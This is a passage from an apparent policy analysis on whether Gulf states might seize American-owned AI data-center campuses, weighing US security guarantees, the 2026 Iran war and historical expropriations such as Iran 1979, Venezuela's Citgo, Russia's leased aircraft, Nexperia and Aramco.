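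The UAE's arms figure comes from the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026). A 1994 defense cooperation agreement provides for joint training, stores of American equipment in the UAE and transfers of advanced weapons, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE and US Defense Systems Cooperation*. Biden named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, a status only one other country has, according to *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026). The status does not oblige the United States to defend the UAE. In May 2025 the two governments signed a nonbinding letter of intent to build a fuller partnership. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the UAE made no progress toward buying F-35s during Trump's visit that month.

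Saudi and American officials expected Trump to give the kingdom a guarantee like Qatar's when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited in November 2025, but the two men signed a Strategic Defense Agreement instead. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the agreement makes it easier for American arms companies to work in the kingdom and commits the Saudis to paying some American costs. The White House mentioned no duty to defend Saudi Arabia. Trump also named the kingdom a major non-NATO ally, a status that brings military and economic privileges but no security commitment, as Daily Sabah's *US designates Saudi major non-NATO ally as MBS visits Washington* explains. A president can end that status without congressional approval after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

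Trump signed the executive order *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (Federal Register, 2025) on September 29, 2025. It commits the United States to treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own security and to respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures," including military ones if necessary. But the order gives Qatar no right it could enforce in court, and the Senate never voted on it. The next president could easily reverse it, according to *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization.

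The order covers only external attacks on Qatar and does not require Qatar to respect American property. A president who wanted to punish Qatar for seizing a data center would have to revoke the guarantee over a dispute the order does not cover.

A president can quickly withdraw such weak commitments, which makes the threat to withdraw them easier to carry out. It also worsens the assurance dilemma, because a ruler could lose the commitments even if he behaved well.

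### Why a ruler might fear losing it

One argument is that no AI campus could be worth seizing if the UAE risked losing American military protection as a result. The UAE has 10 million people, nearly 90% of them foreigners, while Iran has about 90 million, and a few missiles can damage the UAE's reputation for safety. If the United States stopped helping to defend the country, its rulers could lose their income and conceivably their power.

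A wartime forecast gives some idea of the economic part of that loss. Goldman Sachs projected that a prolonged conflict could shrink the Emirati economy by about 5%, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. That is about $27 billion of the roughly $550 billion the economy produces each year. At that rate, the war would have to last more than five years to cost the UAE as much as the $150 billion campus. But the UAE had American help in that war, and its losses without that help could be far worse.

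The economic damage from one short war might therefore not outweigh the gain from seizing a very valuable campus. The argument depends mainly on the danger to the rulers themselves, which nobody can put a dollar figure on. The deterrent should be strongest for a ruling family that believes Iran could destroy its state and that only the Americans can prevent this.

### What withdrawal would cost the Americans

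American forces in the Gulf serve American interests. Al Udeid, a base in Qatar, is the regional headquarters of Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. Qatar has spent more than $8 billion on the base since 2003. The Navy's Fifth Fleet has its headquarters in Bahrain, close to the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas trade. A president who withdrew these forces to punish a host would give up bases that the United States would struggle to replace. The host could also threaten to expel the forces first, so the bases are partly hostages that the host holds against the United States.

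Withdrawing air defenses would also endanger the property Washington was trying to recover. A seized campus would still contain American-owned chips, and other American companies would probably have data centers and employees nearby. If Iran destroyed the campus once the air defenses were gone, the campus's owners would have nothing to get back.

An American threat to withdraw protection may become less believable as a campus becomes more valuable to seize, because the United States would also have more reason to stay. Brookings compares the possible concentration of AI data centers abroad with the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan, and warns that it could lead to new American commitments to defend those sites. Yacoubian and Zabin argue in CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* that computing power will tie the United States to the Gulf more closely than Washington officially admits.

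Washington could impose smaller losses instead. It could postpone Saudi Arabia's F-35s, cancel exercises with the UAE, or suspend the partnership between Emirati forces and the Texas National Guard. Cutting off interceptor missiles would be more serious, because a host uses them up in a war and, as with chips, needs regular deliveries. But withholding them from a country under attack could kill civilians and American troops, so a president would find it easier to delay fighter jets.

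### From the Doha strike to the Iran war

On September 9, 2025, Israel attacked Hamas officials who were meeting in Doha, Qatar, to discuss a ceasefire plan that Trump had endorsed. The strike killed six people but missed its targets. Washington gave Qatar no advance warning, and Trump did not clearly condemn the attack at first. Qatar then suspended its mediation between Israel and Hamas. Within three weeks of the strike, Qatar received the executive order and an apology from the Israeli prime minister.

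Gulf rulers could draw two lessons from this. The first is that hosting the largest American base in the region had not protected Qatar from another American partner. The second is that Qatar got a stronger promise soon after it withheld something Washington wanted, which is bad for deterrence because it suggests that a host can bargain over its protection as well as lose it.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded by attacking the Gulf states. The UAE faced more than 3,000 drone and ballistic missile attacks before a ceasefire in April, and defenders intercepted most of them, according to International Institute for Strategic Studies figures reported in ABC News' *United Arab Emirates says military solutions offer no quick off-ramps* (2026). Iran fired 500 drones and nearly 200 ballistic missiles toward Bahrain, hitting the American naval base,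 homes, the financial district and a desalination plant. In Qatar, strikes on the Ras Laffan energy complex stopped liquefied natural gas production. The executive order had not deterred Iran, but the United States was already at war with Iran, so the attack did not test whether the United States would have entered a war to defend Qatar.

Data centers were among the first targets. On March 1, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The strikes caused structural damage and cut the power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage. The attacks disrupted banking and payments across the region, and Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. Iran also published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Oracle facilities. Its Revolutionary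 Guards threatened Stargate UAE in a video, according to Just Security.

In June, Washington and Tehran agreed to stop fighting and negotiate a permanent settlement within 60 days (Arab News, *Gulf, Arab states welcome US-Iran deal to end war, reopen Hormuz*, 2026). Pinfold and Ghuloom objected in *Gulf states deserve a deal that delivers regional calm* (2026) that the framework left out important Gulf security concerns. The agreement collapsed within weeks, and in July Iranian missiles again hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain. Amazon's servers there and in the UAE had been offline since March.

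The war continues in December 2026, though the two sides are exchanging strikes less often as they contest control of the Strait of Hormuz, according to ABC News' *Iran says war with US remains volatile* (2026). Emirati and Qatari officials met Vice President JD Vance on December 3 to try to revive negotiations. Earlier that week, Trump had said he was no longer seeking an agreement. Saudi Arabia is also fighting the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that has attacked its oil pipelines and airports.

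The war has also given Gulf states a motive for seizure that has little to do with building better AI. Their banks and government services run on American-owned servers. If an American company decided a site was too dangerous and began shipping its servers home, the host might send in state managers to keep the banks working. Washington could hardly punish a partner under attack by removing its missile defenses, especially if the host offered to return the site after the war.

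### Two readings of the war

Emirati officials say the war brought their country closer to the United States. Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the UAE's president, said in November that it had made the relationship "even more important" and central to the country's ability to defend itself. The Emirati ambassador called the partnership "stronger and more determined than ever," according to Combs (2026), in *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says*. Officials who need American weapons would probably say this whatever they thought, but their claim is credible because a country that has just faced 3,000 drones and missiles has good reason to value its defenses. The United States also seems to have loosened chip controls to reward Emirati support in the war.

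By contrast, Joseph Farsakh of CSIS writes that advisers in Gulf governments and royal courts are asking whether alignment with Washington "paint[ed] a target" on their countries. He also writes that Amazon's servers were processing targeting data for American military operations as well as running Gulf banks and public services, and that Washington did not meaningfully consult Gulf governments before it attacked Iran. In his account, the UAE suffered most because it had tied itself most closely to the United States and Israel, and more cautious states such as Qatar and Kuwait suffered less. Reuters' *Iran survives ‘Epic Fury,’ leaving Gulf states exposed and questioning US protection* (2026) likewise found that the war had badly shaken Gulf confidence in American protection.

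The comparison between Gulf states is less clear than Farsakh suggests. The Goldman Sachs forecast he cites gave Qatar and Kuwait the largest losses, up to 14% of their economies. Despite their cautious foreign policy, they had no other way to export oil and gas when Iran closed the strait. Qatar also hosts American forces at Al Udeid, so it was hardly neutral. The UAE may have been a more attractive target for other reasons, including its wealth and its position across the water from Iran.

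The disagreement is about what Iran would do if the Americans left. Iranian Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi says Iran aims at American bases rather than its neighbors, though he concedes that "sometimes maybe one rocket goes out of hand." Attacks on airports, a desalination plant and a financial district are hard to explain as stray rockets. The danger also predates this war. In 2019 an attack on two Saudi oil facilities disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's production, and the UAE was attacked in 2022. The Houthis claimed the Saudi attack, and both countries had fought them in Yemen, so an American departure would not end all of the two countries' conflicts.

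A ruler's answer to this question could decide whether the threat deters him. Suppose he believes that Iran would attack regardless, and values American protection at $300 billion. At a 10% chance of withdrawal, his expected loss is $30 billion. Adding the original figures for assets and chips brings the total to $92 billion, above the $70 billion gain from seizure. If he instead believes that the Americans attract most of the attacks, he might value their protection at only $50 billion. His total expected loss would then be $67 billion, so he would gain by seizing the campus. He might also hope that Iran would leave the campus alone once it was no longer American.

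### Alternatives to American protection

Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defense pact with Pakistan about a week after the Israeli strike on Doha. Pakistan's nuclear weapons might make an enemy hesitate to threaten the kingdom's survival. But they are of little use against drones aimed at pipelines, and Pakistan could not easily replace American intelligence, aircraft and missile defenses. In the Iran war, Pakistan was best known for helping Qatar broker the June deal.

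The Gulf states are also turning to each other for defense. Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed a defense cooperation agreement on November 30, 2026 (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026, *Middle East conflict*). Gulf governments have spent billions of dollars on their defenses since the April ceasefire. Even so, the six monarchies' lack of a coordinated response was a major subject at a security conference in Bahrain in November.

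China could more plausibly replace American technology than American protection. Yacoubian and Zabin consider it a viable AI partner for Saudi Arabia and the UAE because it controls chip exports less tightly. But China has no military presence in the Gulf comparable to America's. A host that moved closer to Beijing might therefore lose less from a chip cutoff, if China could supply enough chips, while remaining just as exposed to Iran.

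A host can also try to reduce its need for protection by improving relations with Iran. The UAE is keeping channels to Tehran open while strengthening its military ties with the United States and Israel, according to RFE/RL's *UAE Seeks To Ease Tensions With Iran*. Reuters found a wider shift in the Gulf toward accommodation. A lasting settlement would be good for the region but would weaken this deterrent, because a ruler who no longer feared Iran would have less reason to fear an American departure.

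Farsakh expects the Gulf states to seek more independence without breaking with Washington, and he doubts that they will redirect their technology investments. That seems the most likely course, because no alternative yet comes close to replacing the Americans. Still, each alternative makes American withdrawal somewhat less frightening, and their combined effect could grow over the life of a campus.

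### Rulers who do not want protection

A threat to withdraw protection deters only a government that wants the protection. A new government might regard American troops as occupiers and welcome their departure, as Iran's revolutionaries did after 1979. Such a government would see little loss in giving up American protection by seizing a campus. It might even see the troops' departure as a gain, in which case S would be negative and the threat would encourage the seizure.

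This weakness is serious because a hostile government is also the most likely to seize American property. The United States has made no public promise to protect Gulf rulers from their own subjects, and even Qatar's guarantee covers only external attack. American protection could therefore deter the current rulers for decades and then lose its effect as soon as someone overthrew them.

A change within a ruling family would be less dramatic and is probably more likely. A new ruler might keep the bases but trust the Americans less than his father did. The deterrent would then weaken gradually, and Washington might not notice, because the new ruler would have good reason to keep praising the alliance in public.

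### Estimating the loss and its probability

An Emirati ruler who fears Iran could value American protection (S) more than any plausible value of a campus, while one who blames the Americans for the war could place almost no value on it. Public evidence suggests S is high for the current Emirati leadership, which has drawn closer to the United States during the fighting. S is harder to judge for Saudi Arabia, which has looked for help elsewhere but still wants American arms.

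The chance of a complete withdrawal (pS) looks much lower than the 10% in the invented example, at least while the war continues. It might rise in peacetime, when Washington would need the bases less, but the host would then need protection less too. Multiplying an average loss by an average probability ignores this inverse relationship and overstates deterrence.

Suppose the host spends half its time at war and half at peace. In wartime it values protection at $300 billion and sees a 2% chance of losing it after a seizure, so its expected loss is $6 billion. In peacetime the figures are $100 billion and 10%, so its expected loss is $10 billion. The average expected loss is therefore $8 billion. Multiplying the average value of $200 billion by the average probability of 6% would give $12 billion, which is 50% too high.

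Washington might well impose smaller punishments after an armed seizure, such as delaying fighter jets or canceling exercises. A 30% chance of a $20 billion loss from these would add $6 billion to the host's expected loss, bringing the security threat's contribution to $14 billion instead of the original $20 billion. With $62 billion from the other two losses, the host's expected loss would be $76 billion, only slightly more than its $70 billion gain. That total also depends on the ruler still wanting American protection, whereas a freeze or a chip cutoff could hurt even a government that had expelled the Americans.

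## When have economic ties failed to stop a seizure?

In the invented example, a ruler who misjudged one number could decide to seize the campus. Governments have made similar decisions about oil fields, airliners and a chipmaker. In four of the five cases below, a state took control of foreign property despite valuable ties abroad. In the fifth, Saudi Arabia bought out its American partners over several years and lost almost nothing.

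| State | What it could lose | When the penalty came |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1979 | About $12 billion in American hands; American arms | Ten days after militants took the embassy |
| Venezuela, 2007 | The American refiner Citgo; foreign oil expertise | The sale of Citgo is still incomplete after 19 years |
| Russia, 2022 | About $300 billion of reserves; aircraft parts | Before Russia took the aircraft |
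| Netherlands, 2025 | Chips packaged in China | Four days after the Dutch order |
| Saudi Arabia, 1973–1980 | American oil expertise, buyers and protection | Never |

### Iran, 1979 to 1981

When the Shah fell in February 1979, American institutions held about $12 billion of Iranian deposits, gold and securities, nearly half of it in the foreign branches of American banks. Iran's air force flew American jets that needed American parts, and the Pentagon held Iranian payments for weapons it had not yet delivered. American companies had stakes in Iranian banks, insurers and factories.

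Iran's new government nationalized banks and insurers in June 1979 and much of heavy industry in July, taking property from American companies. The United States did not freeze Iranian assets in response. On November 4, militants stormed the American embassy and took its staff hostage. President Carter froze Iranian assets ten days later, within hours of Iran's announcement that it would withdraw its money from American banks. He was reacting to the captive diplomats and the threat to the banks, not to the loss of American factories. The lack of a freeze after the nationalizations is a discouraging precedent for the owner of a campus, although no American company lost anything in Iran that summer on the scale of a $30 billion data center.

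The money did little to restrain Iran because the people who cared about it were losing power. Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the embassy takeover, and Prime Minister Mehdi Bazargan, who had wanted workable relations with Washington, resigned two days after it began. The crisis helped Khomeini's followers push the moderates aside, so their gain (G) was power at home, while the country as a whole bore the losses.

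Those losses were serious. Iran could not use its frozen assets for 14 months, and in April 1980 Carter added a trade embargo. The lack of spare parts hurt much more after Iraq invaded in September. But ten days before the invasion, Khomeini had named the return of the assets as one of his four conditions for releasing the hostages, so the war does not fully explain why Iran came to want a deal.

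Algeria carried messages between the United States and Iran, and both accepted the Algiers Accords on January 19, 1981. Because neither trusted the other to go first, the United States moved just under $8 billion into an Algerian account at the Bank of England, and Algeria released the money only after confirming that the 52 remaining hostages had left Iran. About $3.7 billion repaid bank loans, $1.4 billion stayed in the account to cover disputed loans, and Iran received $2.9 billion. Iran also paid into a fund for American companies with claims against it, and a tribunal in The Hague has awarded them more than $2.5 billion. The dispute over money Iran had paid the Pentagon for weapons lasted until January 2016, when Washington returned $400 million with $1.3 billion in interest.

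The deterrence condition fails here mainly because G was political and S was negative for revolutionaries who wanted the Americans gone. The $12 billion did not deter them, but it later helped bring the hostages home. If a host returned a seized campus after a similar delay of 14 months, the chips would have lost between a quarter and two-fifths of their likely three-to-five-year life.

### Venezuela, 2007 to 2026

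Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, has owned all of Citgo since 1990. Citgo has three American refineries that can process 800,000 barrels a day (Blum, 2026, *Paul Singer's Elliott positioned to win Venezuela's forced sale of Citgo Petroleum*). ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips, meanwhile, had stakes in large heavy-oil projects in Venezuela. ConocoPhillips (2026) recalled in a letter to members of Congress that Venezuela had offered foreign companies favorable terms in the early 1990s to get these projects built.

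By 2007 foreign oil companies had built their projects in Venezuela's Orinoco Belt, and the price of oil had roughly tripled in five years. The companies had lost most of their bargaining power, as the obsolescing bargain model predicts. President Hugo Chávez demanded that the state oil company, PDVSA, get at least 60% of each project. Chevron and at least three other foreign companies agreed to new contracts and stayed. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused, and the state took their assets. A State Department spokesman said that Venezuela "has the right to make these kinds of decisions," though he hoped it would pay fair compensation, according to FactCheck.org's *Explaining Trump’s Claim That Venezuela ‘Stole’ U.S. Oil*.

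Chávez split the foreign companies by giving each one something to lose if it fought him. A Gulf host could do the same by offering every American tenant of a campus a smaller share and a new contract. Tenants that accepted would have a reason to lobby against a freeze.

ExxonMobil got little help from Washington, so it went to court itself to freeze Venezuelan assets. In February 2008 it announced a British order freezing up to $12 billion of PDVSA's assets as security for a future arbitration award, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Exxon Mobil Obtains Huge Mareva Injunction Against Venezuelan Oil Company* (2008). The company said American law made it too hard to pursue Citgo, according to Christian Today's *Venezuela rails at Exxon asset freeze 'terrorism'*. Chávez threatened to stop selling oil to the United States unless the freeze ended, Democracy Now! reported in *Venezuela Threatens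 Oil Cutoff After Exxon Wins Asset Freeze* (2008). A British judge canceled the freeze the following month, according to Chow's *U.K. Court Strikes $12B PdVSA Asset Freeze* (2008).

Arbitration took much longer. The United States had no investment treaty with Venezuela, so ConocoPhillips and ExxonMobil filed claims through Dutch subsidiaries under a Dutch treaty, according to Inside Climate News' *Fight Over Venezuelan Oil Highlights Shadowy International Legal System*. ConocoPhillips asked for $30.3 billion and ExxonMobil for $14.7 billion. In 2019 a tribunal awarded ConocoPhillips $8.5 billion plus interest, on top of $2 billion it had won from PDVSA in a separate case. ExxonMobil won $1.6 billion in 2014, which later rulings reduced, and $908 million in another case. Both companies say Venezuela has paid only a fraction of what it owes. The United States has no investment treaty with the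 UAE or Saudi Arabia either, so a campus owner without its own arbitration clause might also need to file through a foreign subsidiary.

### What happened to Citgo

In 2018 Crystallex, a small Canadian mining company, persuaded an American court that it could pursue the refiner Citgo to collect on its claim against Venezuela. Other creditors followed. Their claims total roughly $20 billion, and ConocoPhillips holds more than half of that. In November 2025 a judge approved the $5.9 billion bid from Amber Energy, the Elliott affiliate, which would cover less than a third of the claims. Amber also agreed to pay $2.13 billion to settle with a group of PDVSA bondholders, according to Argus Media's *US Citgo sale hangs in the balance* (2026).

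The bondholders have a claim because PDVSA had used Citgo as security for a bond due in 2020, which let it get some value from an asset it could not quickly sell or move. A Gulf fund could similarly borrow against its stake in an American company before a seizure. If the lender could not recover the money elsewhere, the lender would bear part of the loss from a freeze instead of the fund.

The American capture of President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 did not settle the dispute over Citgo. Venezuela's lawyers are still fighting the sale and now value the refiner at up to $15.1 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Venezuela seeks to block Elliott-backed Citgo acquisition*. A federal appeals panel seemed skeptical of claims that bias had tainted the auction, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale*. In a separate case, another appeals court ruled that Venezuelan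 law should not prevent creditors from enforcing nearly $3 billion of defaulted bonds, according to Law360's *2nd Circuit Rejects Venezuela's Bid To Void $3B In Bonds*.

The Treasury has not given the sale final approval. It has also repeatedly postponed the date when bondholders could take Citgo's shares, through licenses such as the one described in Global Sanctions' *US issues new general licence to delay authorisation of PdVSA bond transactions* (2026). The latest postponement lasts until December 18 (Farnetano, 2026, *OFAC frena embargo de Citgo hasta el 18 de diciembre de 2026*). Mann (2026) reports in *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction* that the mining company Gold Reserve, a losing bidder, has asked the court to cancel the sale and reopen the auction, citing a $12.13 billion bid.

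Citgo was therefore a large hostage, but one that Venezuela would lose only after many years. If Chávez had been certain in 2007 that creditors would take Citgo in 2026, at a loss to Venezuela of $10 billion, and had discounted future losses by 10% a year, he would have valued that loss at only about $1.6 billion. He died in 2013, so he never faced it.

Venezuela lost far more as its oil industry declined. Production fell from about 3 million barrels a day before Chávez to 860,000 in November 2025, according to FactCheck.org. American sanctions and years of mismanagement caused much of the decline, so the 2007 takeover explains only part of it. But the companies that left took skills and capital with them, and ExxonMobil's chief executive called the country "uninvestable" at a White House meeting in January 2026. In the deterrence condition, this loss most resembles C, because Venezuela gave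 up skills and capital that it would need for years.

The condition failed mainly because pA was very low. Washington accepted the takeover in principle, and nobody could quickly reach Citgo. In 2026, Trump cited the loss of American oil assets as a reason for taking charge in Venezuela, a claim FactCheck.org calls an oversimplification. Even then, the companies that had lost assets did not get priority. American officials told oil executives to return and invest heavily if they wanted compensation, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US executives told to return to Venezuela quickly and invest significant capital* (2026). Washington might likewise use a host's frozen money for purposes other than compensating the owners of a seized campus.

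### Russia, 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, it had about $300 billion of central bank reserves that Western governments and Japan could freeze. Its airlines flew mainly Boeing and Airbus planes, which regularly need Western parts. Foreign leasing companies owned more than 500 of these planes, worth roughly $10 billion.

Within four days of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Western governments froze the Russian central bank's foreign reserves. The European Union also banned sales of aircraft parts to Russia and told leasing companies to end their contracts there by March 28. On March 14, after these sanctions were announced, President Vladimir Putin signed a law that let Russian airlines register foreign-owned planes in Russia and keep flying them. More than 400 planes stayed in the country.

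When Russia took the leased foreign planes, its reserves were already frozen and deliveries of aircraft parts had stopped. Returning the planes would not have reversed either measure, so keeping them added almost nothing to Russia's expected losses. The gain was large, because Russian airlines could not have replaced the planes. A campus could face the same danger if Washington had already frozen the host's assets and cut off its chip supply over an unrelated dispute.

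The reserves had also failed to deter the invasion. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said in March 2022 that nobody could have predicted a freeze on the central bank's money. If he was sincere, Moscow had estimated pA at close to zero, even though the true chance was high.

Russia had prepared for American sanctions. In the spring of 2018 it cut its holdings of US Treasury securities from about $96 billion to $15 billion, and moved much of its reserves into euros, gold and Chinese currency. The gold in Moscow and the Chinese currency were safe, but the euros were not, because Europe joined the freeze. Only about $5 billion of the frozen reserves was in the United States. A Gulf fund could likewise move its money from New York to Paris. European governments would probably care less about an American campus than they did about Ukraine, so they would be less likely to join a freeze.

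Russia later took control of foreign businesses too. In April 2023 it put state managers in charge of power companies belonging to Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper, and said it was responding to hostile acts against Russian property abroad. Germany had already taken control of the German subsidiaries of Gazprom and Rosneft. In July Russia also took control of Danone's and Carlsberg's Russian businesses. The foreign owners kept legal ownership but lost operational control. Danone and Carlsberg eventually recovered their businesses, then soon sold them to Russian buyers at low prices.

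The leasing companies filed claims with their insurers. AerCap, the largest, claimed about $3.5 billion, and in June 2025 a London court ordered insurers to pay it more than $1 billion. Russia also paid for some of the planes through insurance settlements, partly so that its airlines could fly them abroad without the risk that a foreign court would impound them. Even after the freeze, the wish to fly abroad gave Russia a reason to compensate the owners.

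Of these cases, airliners are the most similar to AI chips because both depend on a foreign supplier. Russian airlines kept most of the planes flying for years by stripping some for parts and buying other parts through third countries. This should lower confidence that seized chips would quickly become useless. A cluster can also keep working after some of its chips fail, whereas an airliner cannot safely fly without a working engine. But chips fall further behind newer models every year, while an old airliner can still carry as many passengers as it did when it was new.

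Freezing an asset can still deter its owner, because the government that froze it could later confiscate it. Moscow repeatedly threatened to take the remaining Western companies in Russia if the West confiscated Russia's reserves. In December 2025 European leaders considered using the reserves to fund a loan to Ukraine, but decided to borrow the money instead. Belgium, where most of the reserves are, had feared lawsuits and retaliation. Each side seems to have held back partly because the other could still confiscate its assets.

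### The Netherlands and Nexperia, 2025 to 2026

Nexperia, which is headquartered in the Netherlands, makes simple, cheap chips for cars and other products. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it for about $4.3 billion in 2019, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech's Shares Fall After Chinese Firm Loses Dutch Court Case*. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The Dutch state corresponds to the host of an AI campus, Wingtech to the campus's owner, and Beijing to Washington.

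In late 2023, Nexperia's management asked the Dutch government to help it gain recognition as a Dutch company, after its Chinese ownership caused trouble with several Western governments. In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, including Nexperia's owner, Wingtech. The Dutch economy ministry took control one day after it became clear that the restrictions would cover Nexperia, according to Bits&Chips, a Dutch technology magazine. AP's *Dutch court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia and upholds Chinese CEO's suspension* reported that the government also cited fears about how Wingtech was running the company. Doing nothing would also have harmed the Dutch, and avoiding that harm was much of what they hoped to gain by acting.

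China responded on October 4, four days after the order, by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Carmakers around the world ran short of parts within weeks, and Honda halted production at a factory in Mexico. The Dutch government suspended the order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it.

China's cutoff was only one of several changes in those weeks that could explain why the Dutch backed down. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the end of October, Washington suspended its new export rule for a year, which removed one of the reasons for the Dutch order. Beijing had also begun to let some chips out before the Dutch backed down, so the two sides seem to have traded concessions. Still, the Dutch probably would not have moved so quickly if car factories had been running normally.

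Wingtech did not get Nexperia back. The Enterprise Chamber, a court in Amsterdam, had separately suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in the company with an independent custodian. China could pressure the minister, but the minister could not order the judges to change their ruling. In February 2026 the court kept the suspension and the custodianship in place and ordered an investigation into the company. The minister's order played no role in that decision, according to an explanation on Rechtspraak, the website of the Dutch courts.

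Nexperia has since split in practice. It lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries in the fourth quarter of 2025 and recorded $1.18 billion of one-off losses for the year, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). That is more than a quarter of what Wingtech had paid for the whole company. Wingtech's shares have fallen over 70% in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. The Chinese units have found other suppliers, and the Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

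The number of lawsuits is still growing. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants over what it calls a competing supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). A Chinese court has frozen some of Nexperia's assets. On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in China and not to obstruct Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

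The court-appointed officials running Nexperia may now look for new investors. Wingtech says they proposed leaving it with the Chinese companies and only a minority stake in the rest, which it calls "expropriation." The officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech and say they are not currently preparing to sell a majority stake. Nexperia's interim chief executive said in November that the two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

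An economic tie that fails to deter a seizure can still lead a government to reverse its decision within weeks, but it may not restore the business. In the Nexperia dispute, each side kept the part of the company on its own territory and began to replace the rest. An American company that recovered its campus after such a dispute might find that the host had replaced the company's engineers and connected the chips to the host's systems, and that customers had moved elsewhere.

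The deterrence condition failed here because the Dutch saw C as too low to deter them. They may have underestimated the chance that China would stop exports, or the harm this would do. They also had less to lose than the world's carmakers, since the largest factories at risk were in Germany, Japan and the Americas. A penalty that falls mostly on other countries does little to deter the host, though those countries may put pressure on it afterward.

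### Saudi Aramco, 1973 to 1980

At the start of the 1970s, Aramco was wholly owned by four American companies that later became Chevron and ExxonMobil. They had the engineers, tankers, refineries and customers, while Saudi Arabia had the oil and the power to change the terms. The kingdom also relied on American protection and, as oil prices rose, bought more and more US Treasury securities.

Algeria, Libya and Iraq were nationalizing foreign oil companies at the time, and any Saudi government would have found it hard to leave Aramco in American hands. The oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, proposed that the state buy a growing share of the company instead of nationalizing it outright. The state acquired 25% in 1973 and raised its share to 60% in 1974. The two sides agreed on a full transfer in 1976, and Saudi Arabia finished paying in 1980.

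The American companies lost their ownership but kept much of their business. Under the 1976 terms, they went on providing services for 21 cents a barrel and could market about 80% of the kingdom's oil. Saudi Arabia kept the people who ran its oil fields, and Washington imposed none of the three losses.

By paying, Saudi Arabia got most of what it would have gained from a seizure, with almost no risk of losing its assets, foreign expertise or American protection. Confiscation would have saved it little, because the price was based on the book value of the wells and equipment, not the value of the oil in the ground, and was small compared with the country's oil revenue.

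Book value would also be a bargain for a host that wanted a campus. If a company spreads the cost of a $29,000 chip evenly over five years, the chip's book value after three years is $11,600. The host could offer that sum when computing power was scarce and the chip was worth much more. A president would find it even harder to justify a freeze if the company's own accounts supported the host's price.

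Like Saudi Arabia, Venezuela did this too. It paid about 20 foreign oil companies around $1 billion after nationalizing the industry in 1976, and some of them stayed on as contractors. An energy economist at Rice University told NPR that the companies did not find the arrangement controversial. Venezuela's 2007 takeover led to two decades of litigation, so how a state takes property matters more than whether it does.

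Aramco also shows how little ownership can matter in a crisis. In October 1973, when the Americans still owned 75% of the company, the Saudi government ordered it to cut production and stop shipping oil to the United States. Aramco's American managers obeyed because they might have lost the whole business if they had refused. A host government could likewise direct a campus's computing power by giving orders to its operator, without seizing the campus.

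### Patterns and limits

Penalties came fastest when a government could block something by decree. China cut off Nexperia's exports in four days, and Western governments froze Russia's reserves in about the same time. Creditors who had to rely on courts are still waiting for Citgo. This supports the earlier estimate that a threat to halt chip shipments would be more believable than a threat to claim the host's property.

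The four failures do not show that rulers ignore penalties they expect. Iran had watched Washington tolerate its nationalizations, and Venezuela had reason to think that Citgo was out of reach. Russia had already suffered the main penalties before it took the planes. The Dutch acted before China had publicly threatened them over Nexperia. No other government in these four cases announced beforehand exactly how it would respond to a seizure. The cases therefore cannot show how well a clear and specific American warning to a campus host would work. Iran is the strongest evidence that such a warning might still fail, because its new leaders gained politically from defying the United States.

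Economic ties had more effect after a seizure than before it. They helped free the hostages in Iran and probably hastened the suspension of the Dutch order. But none of the owners in the four failures recovered a working business they could keep. Compensation after several years might satisfy shareholders, but it would not stop the host from using the computing power in the meantime.

Five cases are too few to estimate how often economic ties deter seizures, and four of them are included because the ties failed. Successful deterrence usually leaves no event to study. If ties had prevented 95 out of 100 seizures that governments were considering, a list of actual seizures would contain only the other five. Thousands of foreign-owned factories and oil fields have operated for decades without a takeover, but most governments probably never wanted to seize them, so this is weak evidence that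 ties deter seizures.

Most of these cases also differ from the Gulf today. Iran's government was revolutionary, Russia was fighting a war against a country the West was arming, and the Netherlands had close allies on its side. Only Saudi Arabia in the 1970s was a rich Gulf monarchy with American protection, as the likely hosts are now. It wanted control of the most valuable property in the country and gained it within seven years without a serious quarrel. A buyout on the host's terms may therefore be a more likely threat to American ownership of a Gulf campus than seizure by force.

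## What do studies of many expropriations show?

Researchers have compiled lists of expropriations going back to the 1920s, with enough cases to compare governments that took foreign property with those that did not. Much of the best evidence concerns oil, because an oil takeover is hard to miss and the price of oil is public.

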